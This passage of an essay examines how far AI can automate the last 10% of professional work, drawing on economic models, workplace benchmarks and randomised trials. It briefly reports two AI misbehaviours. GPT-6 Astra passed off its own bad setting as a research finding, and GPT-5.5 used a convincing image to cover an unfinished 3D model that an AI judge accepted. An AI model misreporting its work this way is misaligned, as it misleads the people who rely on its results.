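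Demirer and co-authors tested the theory on 872 US occupations. No dataset shows the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked a language model to put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in a plausible order. They combined this with data on which tasks people brought to Claude. AI-executed tasks came in longer runs than in 1,000 random reshufflings, though the average run was only 1.45 tasks long, so more than half of the runs were single tasks.

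They also found that, among occupations with similar exposure, a scattering score 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 went with a share of AI-executed tasks 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. The relationship disappeared under a stricter definition of the tasks that AI can do. In a third test, they compared similar activities in different occupations. An activity was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to go to AI for each task immediately before or after it that also went to AI. Whether tasks two places away went to AI made no difference.

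All three results fit the theory, but none shows that automating one step caused a neighbouring step to be automated. The sequences are a language model's guesses, and the conversations come from one company's product and date from early 2025 or before. AI agents now work through much longer sequences on their own, so chains are probably more common today than in these data.

### Whether the expert part remains

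Cost and position help explain which tasks stay with people, but not how much those tasks pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), whose work Gans draws on for the accounting clerk, argue in *Expertise* that pay depends on whether automation removes the simpler or the more expert parts of a job. Removing the simpler parts tends to raise pay and reduce employment, while removing the more expert parts does the reverse.

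Autor and Thompson tested this on four decades of changes in American occupations and found both patterns. Inventory clerks are an example of the second. Computers took over their most expert tasks, and as MIT Sloan reports, their number more than doubled while their real wages fell by 13%. Looking at only headcount or only pay would give a misleading picture of how the occupation fared.

The same task may be the hardest part of one job and the easiest part of another. Calculating prices might be the most skilled thing a stock clerk does but trivial for an accountant. If software takes over that task, the clerk's remaining work requires less expertise and the accountant's requires more. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply this to AI and expect the same technology to make some elite occupations harder to enter while opening others to more people.

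In his lecture *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) contrasts ride-hailing with accounting. Ride-hailing removed the need for expert knowledge of the streets but left the labour of driving. In accounting, technology removed supporting tasks and left the expertise.

In his argument about the last 10%, Amodei assumes that automation leaves people with the expert work, as in the accounting case. The farmers and programmers in his examples keep the part of the job that needs judgement and become much more productive at it. But AI is already good at many expert tasks. A translator whose software now produces the translation may be left with formatting and checking names, which far more people can do. Automating 90 percent of the work could make both accountants and translators busier, but probably only the accountants would earn more.

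In Demirer's model, firms can have a reason to automate the expert part first. In one example, a step takes a highly skilled worker five hours. AI succeeds at it only one time in eight, but a worker with a fifth of the skill can instruct the AI and check an attempt in an hour. Using AI takes eight hours on average, but if pay is proportional to skill, it costs about a third as much, so the firm prefers it. This works only if the less skilled worker can recognise a bad result in work they could not do themselves, which seems doubtful in many professions.

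### Responsibility, law and the wish for a person

Some tasks stay with people even if AI does them well and cheaply. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing, or the party must sign if it has no lawyer. The signature makes that person answerable for what the document claims. European Union data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

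Such rules reserve very little work for people. A lawyer has to sign the filing but doesn't have to write it, and a bank employee who reviews an automated refusal doesn't have to assess the application from scratch. A lawyer who may have to pay for an error will read carefully, but one who faces no consequences could approve a hundred documents a day. Legal limits therefore protect a job much better when they come with liability. Legislators can also remove these limits, particularly if a limit makes a service expensive and AI makes fewer errors than the person who signs.

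Other limits are moral. Many people would object to a machine deciding how long someone goes to prison, even if its sentences were more consistent than a judge's. They may think such a decision should come from someone who can show mercy and has to live with having made it.

Customers may also prefer a person. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, and today no human player can compete with the best chess programs. People still follow human tournaments because they care about who is playing as well as the quality of the moves. The same may be true of art, live music or a conversation with a nurse.

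Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this preference will protect much work. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI performed as well as the world's best, was available at any hour, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He treats the "human touch" as a quality that AI can make up for with more computing power, so it raises the cost of automation but doesn't rule it out.

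The argument is persuasive for services that people buy for their results. A parent with a sick child wants the right diagnosis and will probably accept it from a machine. The argument is much weaker for chess, because even a far more powerful program can't provide a contest between two people. Therapy is somewhere in between, because some patients only want to get better, while others also want another person to understand them. Price matters too, since someone who would pay 20% more to deal with a person may not pay ten times as much. A preference that seems strong today could therefore shrink as AI gets cheaper.

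### How firms regroup the remaining tasks

Once AI has taken over part of a process, the firm has to divide the rest into jobs. A worker who does several tasks needs the skills for all of them, and in Demirer's model the firm pays for all those skills all day, even during the simplest task. Splitting the tasks between two workers avoids this but adds a *hand-off cost*, the time one worker takes to pass work to the other. The cost of a job is the sum of the skills it requires multiplied by the hours it takes, including any hand-off.

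In one of the paper's examples, a process has two tasks. The first takes four hours and needs a skill of 2, and the second takes two hours and needs a skill of 4. The hand-off between them takes five hours. With AI, each task takes two hours and needs a skill of 2.

| | One broad job | Two specialist jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36 | 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26 |
| With AI | (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16 | 2 × (2 + 5) + 2 × 2 = 18 |

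Without AI, specialists are cheaper, because a generalist would be paid at an expert's rate for four hours of simple work. With AI, both tasks take little time, but handing the work from one person to another still takes five hours, so the firm combines the two jobs. If this is typical, firms will need fewer people for the same output, and those who remain will have broader jobs.

A broad job can require more skill overall even when AI makes each task easier. In one example, two specialists each do one task that requires a skill of 3. AI lowers the requirement to 2 per task and the firm merges the jobs, so the one remaining worker needs a total skill of 4. Someone who studies only the individual tasks could see this as deskilling, even though the worker may find the job more demanding.

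Firms could also use more specialists. AI can write the summaries and messages that workers exchange when they pass work on. Demirer and co-authors leave this out of their model but expect it to favour specialists, since hand-offs would cost less. Specialists would also gain if supervising the AI took more skill than doing the work by hand.

The change may be abrupt. In a third example, an expert does a short, difficult step and a less skilled worker does a long, easy one. As AI improves, it first helps with the easy step, and the expert's job stays the same. Then the firm suddenly gives both steps to AI and keeps only the less skilled worker to supervise, even though the AI succeeds at the expert's step only about one time in five. The supervisor needs about six attempts on average to get a good result, but those attempts cost slightly less than the expert's time, the hand-off and the AI-assisted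 easy step together. As in Demirer's other examples, this works only if the supervisor can tell a good result from a bad one.

These numbers are illustrations, and Demirer's tests cover only which steps go to AI, not how firms redraw jobs. Autor considers in his slides whether organisations have to change to make use of AI, and writes, "We know almost nothing about this so far". He adds that earlier technologies usually required such changes. The job descriptions of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how the remaining work will be divided.

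### What remains in the long run

Restrepo asks what happens if AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines, and computing power keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" when the economy as a whole, rather than a single job, needs more and more of it to keep growing. If the supply of that work didn't grow, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, logistics and science. "Supplementary" work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

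His main result is that AI ends up doing all types of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. As computing power grew, so would energy output, but human hours would not. Another delivery would become more and more valuable compared with another unit of energy, until it was worth using some computing power for deliveries. Work can stay exclusively human only if the economy doesn't need more of it. He answers the argument from comparative advantage the same way, since a large enough trading partner produces both goods instead of specialising.

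People would still earn wages in this economy, but at most what it would cost to replace them with computing power. If replacing an hour of a lawyer's work took computing power that could otherwise produce $300 of output, the lawyer would earn at most $300 an hour, even if the economy became a thousand times larger. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed, but labour's share of income to fall towards zero because computers would supply far more computing power than people. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second, so ten billion brains would perform up to 10^28, while the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54.

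In the O-ring model, automating nine tasks makes the worker on the tenth more valuable. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows how this can hold under partial automation and reverse under full automation. Growiec models a task with two sub-tasks that cannot replace each other. While one of them needs a person, better machines for the other make human work scarcer and more valuable, and labour's share of output rises towards one. Once machines can do both, people and machines become substitutes and labour's share falls towards zero. Going from 90% to 100% automation would reverse the trend, so rising pay for the last 10% is no evidence that pay will keep rising.

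Restrepo's conclusion also conflicts with the idea of lasting partial automation, though much of the difference comes from the assumptions. Li and colleagues hold the price of computing fixed and ask what a firm would do now. Restrepo assumes computing power grows without limit, so the cost of near-perfect accuracy eventually stops being an obstacle for any work the economy needs. His model doesn't include a timeline, so it is consistent with high costs keeping people in a task for decades, or for only a couple of years if AI improves quickly.

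The disagreement about customers' preferences is harder to resolve. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can replace any human work. But if people want some services only from other people, and would pay ever more for them as their incomes grow, those services would be bottlenecks that AI cannot remove. Wages for that work would rise with the economy, as in Growiec's partial case. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include the arts, hospitality and the work of judges, which are among the services people seem most likely to want from a person.

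## Tests of how much of a job AI can do

Restrepo's model describes where automation might end. To find out how close AI is to doing 90% of a profession's work today, researchers can estimate which of the profession's tasks AI could speed up, record which tasks people already use AI for, or give AI the tasks and have experienced workers grade the results. The answers differ widely, largely because the methods measure different things.

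### Exposure scores

Most exposure scores go back to a rule that Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her co-authors published in 2023. They took the tasks that O\*NET lists for each occupation and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each one without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately. A task counted as directly exposed if a chat model alone could save that much time. One version of the score gave half weight to tasks that would also need new software built around the model.

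The rule made sense when few people had used language models at work, but its scores are weak evidence about 90% automation. If AI halves the time for every task in a job, the job's exposure is 100%, yet the worker still takes part in every task and gets only twice as much done. The raters also never saw a model attempt the task, so they had to imagine how well it would do. The score leaves out how long each task takes, what the AI costs, and how long someone needs to check its work.

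### Possible use and observed use

Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory matched millions of conversations with Claude to about 800 occupations to compare what AI could do with what people use it for (Estrada, 2026, *The white-collar jobs most exposed to AI, according to Anthropic’s own data*). In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks, but Claude was handling about 33%. The gap was similar in business, finance, law and office administration.

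The theoretical figure of 94% counts tasks that AI could speed up by more than 50%, which is close to Eloundou's rule, but Estrada writes that AI can "theoretically automate" them. If all tasks take equally long and AI halves the time for 94% of them, the worker becomes about 1.9 times as fast. If AI did those tasks completely and nobody had to check its work, the worker would be almost 17 times as fast.

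The 33% figure is firmer because it is based on what people did. But it leaves out work done with other companies' models, and a conversation about a task shows only that someone brought it to Claude, not that Claude did it well. The comparison dates from spring 2026, and the observed share has probably risen since.

The gap may exist because firms are slow to adopt AI, because the AI lacks access to the files it needs, or because it is not good enough at tasks that raters thought it could do. Grading finished work is the most direct way to check the last explanation.

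### Tests that grade finished work

Four large tests measure how much of a job AI can do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had people with relevant job experience rate AI's answers to text tasks from across the O\*NET catalogue. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers and gave AI agents the same briefs. APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

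| Test | Work tested | Typical time for a person | AI succeeds if | Earlier top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT task study | 12,078 examples of 6,648 text tasks | 1 to 10 hours | An experienced worker rates the answer usable without edits | About 60% on 1.5-hour tasks (spring 2024) | Above 70% on the same length (third quarter of 2025) |
| GDPval | 220 graded tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | An expert judges it at least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
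| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours on average | A reasonable client would accept it as matching the freelancer's work | 2.5% (2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 professional tasks in the original version | 2 hours on average | An AI judge finds that it meets a list of criteria | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (newer version of the test) |

Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to estimate which O\*NET tasks a language model could shorten by at least 10%, and tested only those. Five of 41 models answered each example, and raters scored the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. Across all models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7 and 27% scored 9.

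Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair tasks had the highest, at 69.0%. The test left out purely physical work, so the 69.0% covers a mechanic's written tasks but none of the repairs, and it doesn't mean that mechanics are closer to automation than lawyers. None of the study's success rates measures the share of a job that AI can do.

The study found that AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had found that success fell about four times as steeply with length in research and software tasks. If AI failed mainly at long tasks, the last 10% of a job's tasks could take up most of the week. If success depends as little on length as the study found, the remaining tasks would come in all lengths, and automating 90% of the tasks would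 save closer to 90% of the time.

If progress continues at the recent pace, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% by 2030, which they call an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that an earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings instead of more than 60,000, led to a forecast of 80–95% by 2029. Even these rates would leave people a lot of work, because someone has to find out which results contain a failure. In an O-ring job of ten tasks, AI whose failures are independent of each other would get all ten right 28% of the time at 88% per task, and 74% of the time at 97%.

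### What checking does to the GDPval score

GDPval comes closer to professional work, because the AI has to produce spreadsheets, slides and reports, often from reference files. Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's version with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. In the first round, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with its work judged better 60% of the time and equal 14% of the time.

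Patwardhan and colleagues also timed the work, which gives a rare measurement of checking time. The professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and the graders took 109 minutes to assess a result, so *c* was about 0.27. At that value, automating 90% of a job makes the worker about 2.9 times as fast, rather than ten times.

That figure still assumes that all the AI's work is good enough to use. Suppose instead that the expert tries AI once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the AI's version is worse than a professional's. If *w* is the share of tasks on which the AI's version is good enough, and the AI's own running time is negligible, then

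expected minutes = 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals and won 39% of comparisons. Once review and rework are included, an expert using it is only 1.1 times as fast as one working without AI. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons, and at that rate the formula gives a speed-up of 1.9. If AI never fell short, the speed-up would be 3.7, limited by the time spent checking, as in the formula for the whole job.

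Some of the assumptions in the time calculation are too pessimistic. The graders were new to each task, while someone who had assigned the work might review it faster. An expert could also often repair a weak result instead of starting again, since the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing entries was that they were acceptable but worse than the professional's. However, about 3% of the ratings of those entries were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would have been harmful or dangerous, and the calculation doesn't include the consequences of missing such a failure.

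### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, because the AI has to deliver a complete project. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and another wanted an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Freelancers charged an average of $633 per project, and the median was $200.

At the first release, the best agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparisons from November, in which its Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the mid-2026 results, success rates were no lower on longer projects, which fits the MIT finding.

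The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in AI use at a success rate of 15.8%, more than the average freelancer charged. At a rate of 41.3%, the figure would be about $360. These are upper limits on the cost of AI use, because most attempts stayed below the cap, but they leave out the time the client spends rejecting the other projects.

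Rejecting a project can also take skill. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. APEX-Agents also relies on an AI judge, but its judge mostly checks specific facts, which is easier than deciding whether a client would accept a design.

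### From a score to a job

GDPval tests only part of the work in its 44 occupations, so a score of 74% does not mean that AI can do 74% of that work. Its 220 graded tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks used for the comparison, or 14%. GDPval also includes only occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. In an occupation at that threshold, AI that did every digital task perfectly would cover only 60% of all tasks, and AI that succeeded at 74% of the digital tasks would cover about 44%. In an entirely digital occupation, it would cover 74%. By this rough and generous estimate, no occupation in the test was at 90% in February 2026. Models have improved since, so an entirely digital occupation may now be close, and software engineering is the most likely to reach 90% first. Better software alone can't bring an occupation to 90% if two fifths of its work is done away from the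 computer.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, with important gaps. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is "just one task among many".

Before the AI starts a test, someone has also done part of the job by deciding what the client needs, finding the relevant files and writing clear instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. In a real job, a person might keep this work, and it could easily take more than 10% of the week.

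In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that workers usually go back and forth with clients and colleagues, while these tests give the AI a single set of instructions. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed such interaction. Workers also have to follow company policy and keep several projects apart. APEX-Agents imitates some of this by hiding the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham conclude that AI that scored highly on these tests would shift professionals from doing tasks towards delegating and checking them, as has happened to programmers, but would not automate whole professions.

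### Where the scores may be too low

Scores also go out of date quickly. The newest models in the MIT study come from the third quarter of 2025, and several stronger models have since replaced the one that scored 74% on GDPval. The latest score on the Remote Labor Index is more than 16 times the first.

Part of that rise came from a better set-up. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later gave them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it. The agents still had some handicaps, such as no access to Photoshop, which doesn't run on their Linux computers. In GDPval, a general instruction to check files carefully before submitting them, along with a few technical improvements, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. Low scores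 can therefore result from a poor set-up, which an employer could fix.

The standard of comparison may also be high. An AI that loses to a professional with 14 years' experience could still do better than the person who would otherwise get the task. Most of the tests allow no feedback, although a human professional would usually get comments on a draft.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear endings because those are easy to grade repeatedly. As evidence, he pointed out that models had matched professionals on GDPval within months while the economic effects of AI stayed small. Slow adoption could also explain the small effects, and people grade GDPval, so ease of grading is only part of the problem there. Ho proposed giving AI the tasks that people do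 in their actual jobs and asking whether those people would use the result.

Ho tested AI on three tasks from his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data, but after two rounds and about 40 comments, Ho still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. The third task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, takes him about two hours of dull work. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site, then made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI an even chance of managing the first task by late 2027, the third by mid-2028 and the second by around the turn of 2029.

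Ho's test is weak evidence because it used only three tasks, which he had picked expecting them to be hard, and relied on one person's taste. In October 2026, Epoch ran a larger follow-up on a wider range of its regular work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The share of work done is therefore 65% if measured by criteria met and 0% if measured by finished tasks.

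The failures also show that mistakes in such work can be hard to catch by reading the report alone. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported this as a discovery about the models it was studying. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

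Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Ho expects his work to shift to other tasks as AI takes over ones like this, though he can't fully predict which. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the answers well enough to ask a good follow-up.

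## Controlled experiments on speed, quality and use of time

Benchmarks test AI alone, but in most jobs a person still works alongside it. The important questions for the last 10% are therefore how much more that person gets done and what they do with any time they save. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to measure this, because keen or unusually capable workers may adopt it first. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI. The groups then differ on average only in their access to AI, so if one does clearly better, AI is very probably the reason.

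Comparisons are cleanest when everyone does the same task, so most researchers assign one and allow an hour or two for it. This limits what they can learn about jobs. Someone who finishes an assigned memo early can't use the spare time to call a client or start another memo. The employer can't merge two jobs, and customers can't respond to a lower price by buying more. These adjustments determine whether the remaining work grows or the job shrinks. To observe them, researchers have to follow people doing their own work for months, and few have done so.

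### Set tasks with early chatbots

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran one of the first such controlled experiments in 2023. Workers who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks 37% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher, according to the summary in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026).

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the model's ability, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

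GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve that task, but the result still matters for any job that is partly automated. Consultants could have ignored the model's answer if they had known it would get that task wrong, so at least some of the loss came from misplaced trust.

### Newer models in law

Legal researchers have run similar trials with successive models, which makes it easier to see what changes as AI improves. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the answers without knowing who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly. Where AI improved quality, the weakest students gained most.

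*AI-Powered Lawyering* tested two newer tools with students on six legal tasks. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and the other was Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources and bases its answers on them. Both improved the quality of the students' work and still saved them time. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. A gain of 140% means 2.4 times as much work, which is still far from ten times, and the students stayed involved in the tasks from start to finish.

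The form of AI help also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and co-authors, in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. The students took 30% less time and did no worse when AI highlighted the relevant passages, but they were neither faster nor better when it summarised the complaint. A plausible reason is that a highlight takes the reader straight to the original text, while a careful reader has to check a summary against the original.

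The 2026 paper applies this to a job that consists mostly of checking. When a person sued by a creditor doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and someone has to review whether the request is in order. The researchers built an assistant that marks passages and cites its sources, and tested it in a randomised trial on debt cases. Reviewers who used it were faster and more accurate.

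### Business, design and advertising

The human study in *CoworkerBench* (2026) comes closer to a working day. Its 54 participants, American professionals in business and financial operations with five to ten years of experience, worked at a simulated desk with an inbox, documents, deadlines and coworkers played by an AI model. The judge that scored AI agents at this desk also scored the participants, using the same list of checks. An AI assistant raised the participants' scores by 21 points, with a likely range of 15 to 27.

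That is a large gain for experienced people doing mixed work, but it measures how many requirements they met in the day and doesn't show how they spent their time. The researchers also dropped seven workdays because the tasks needed bulk spreadsheet edits that nobody could make at the simulated desk in the time allowed.

In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, researchers at the design software company Figma studied whether AI lets people do work that people in another occupation used to do (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and gave half of each group access to Figma Make, which changes designs from written instructions. Participants had to convert a social media app to dark mode, add an entry to a menu and build a comment panel that opens on a click. Among those who finished, people with AI took about 20% less time.

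Most of that gain came from the managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. The designers saved time only on the comment panel, the most complex task, and their overall saving was too small to distinguish from chance. If this holds outside the laboratory, AI could move simple design work from designers to managers. Measuring only designers' speed would not reveal that shift.

The 20% needs some caution, partly because Figma was testing its own product. The tool was assigned at random, but who finished was not random, so the finishers in the two groups may differ in skill. Participants also received a picture of the result they had to produce, while in real design work, deciding what the result should look like is often the harder part.

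In Ju and Aral (2025), *Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2,234 people made advertisements, some with a human teammate and others with an AI agent. Those with an agent produced 50% more ads per person, and the text was better. If each member of a human pair is credited with half of the pair's ads, one person with an agent made about three quarters as many as two people together. An employer that replaced one of every two people with an agent would therefore lose about a quarter of its output, unless the remaining people worked longer.

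People in the mixed teams also delegated 17% more, and more of their messages were about the task. However, Ju and Aral found that the ads became more alike and the images were no better.

### Email, meetings and documents

The largest trial of people doing their own jobs ran from September 2023 to October 2024. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and video meeting programs. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tracked both groups' use of these programs for six months.

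The table shows weekly hours. Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the researchers used the random assignment to estimate how Copilot itself affected them.

| Activity | Hours per week before | Average change with access to Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
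| Working time in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Word documents | 1.6 | no clear change | no clear change |

Regular Copilot users spent 31% less time on email while replying to about as many conversations, and just as promptly. They also spent less time on email outside working hours. They used Copilot most often in meetings, for example to get a summary, but spent as much time in meetings as before. They didn't complete more documents, but documents that several people worked on were finished about three days (25%) sooner.

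Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for this pattern. People may want to do more of some activities when they get easier, which uses up the time saved. Or people may be able to change only what they control alone. Someone can change how they sort their inbox without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree.

The details favour the second explanation. If AI had made meetings more useful and people had wanted more of them, the types of meeting should have changed, but they barely did. The one change in meetings was that people with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which individuals could do alone. However, the trial was a weak test of what a whole team would do, because only about 12% of the typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot. Even in the half of the sample with the most such colleagues, the average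 was 37%.

The time people saved on email bears on the 90% question because, on the hopeful account, they would put it into their more valuable tasks. Regular users did gain about four hours a week in long blocks without email, but that is close to what one would expect from their spending 3.6 hours less on email. The researchers couldn't see the content or quality of anyone's work, so they don't know how people used those blocks. People may have thought harder about a difficult problem, which would be the focus effect, or done routine work in another program.

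The saving of 3.6 hours was small, at 9% of a 40-hour week, which is enough for a speed-up of 1.1 if the worker uses all of it well. People also varied widely in how much they used the tool. The average participant used Copilot in 6% of weeks in one firm and 75% in another, and a person's firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. These results come from an early assistant that drafted and summarised on request. Agents that complete whole tasks could free far more time, but better AI would not by itself remove the need to agree with colleagues on new ways of working.

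### Experienced programmers who got slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, also let people choose their own work, but timed each task. The METR researchers recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

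Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly assigned each task, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. Together, the developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025. The time for each task included making any changes a reviewer asked for after the developer submitted the code.

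The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers thought they had needed 0.8 times as long with AI but had needed 1.19 times as long, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. An error that large could hide most of the gains people usually report from AI, or make them appear where there are none, so self-reported speed-ups are weak evidence.

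The researchers also used screen recordings to note what the developers were doing in each interval of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing instructions, waiting for AI, and reading its output, and were idle slightly more often.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI's output and 4% waiting for it. By a rough calculation, even if both had taken no time, the tasks would still have taken about 4% longer with AI than without it. Becker and colleagues found evidence for several other causes. The developers expected too much of AI, and they knew their code so well that it had little to add. The models were unreliable in such large projects, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions. The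 models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down.

In the trial, tasks with AI produced 47% more lines of code relative to the time the developers had predicted. This matters for studies that count code or pull requests, because someone who saw only the line count would have concluded that AI made these developers more productive.

### People who won't work without AI

The 2025 result applied to skilled developers working in familiar code with models that are now well out of date, and METR expected better models to reverse it. In August 2025, it began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (likely range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (likely range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, and METR (2026) considers the results an unreliable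 guide to how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. A participant in the original trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had also held back large, open-ended projects and work that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

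This can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 4% less with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 56 hours to about 19, which makes the developer 2.9 times as fast. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, because each large task would take 18 hours longer if it were randomly assigned to be done by hand, the researchers measure a saving of 4%.

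Nobody knows how many such tasks the developers held back. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this selection by giving more weight to the kinds of task and developer that were probably missing. This raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, under assumptions that deliberately favour high gains. The method can only reweight tasks that developers submitted, so it would miss the two large ones in the example.

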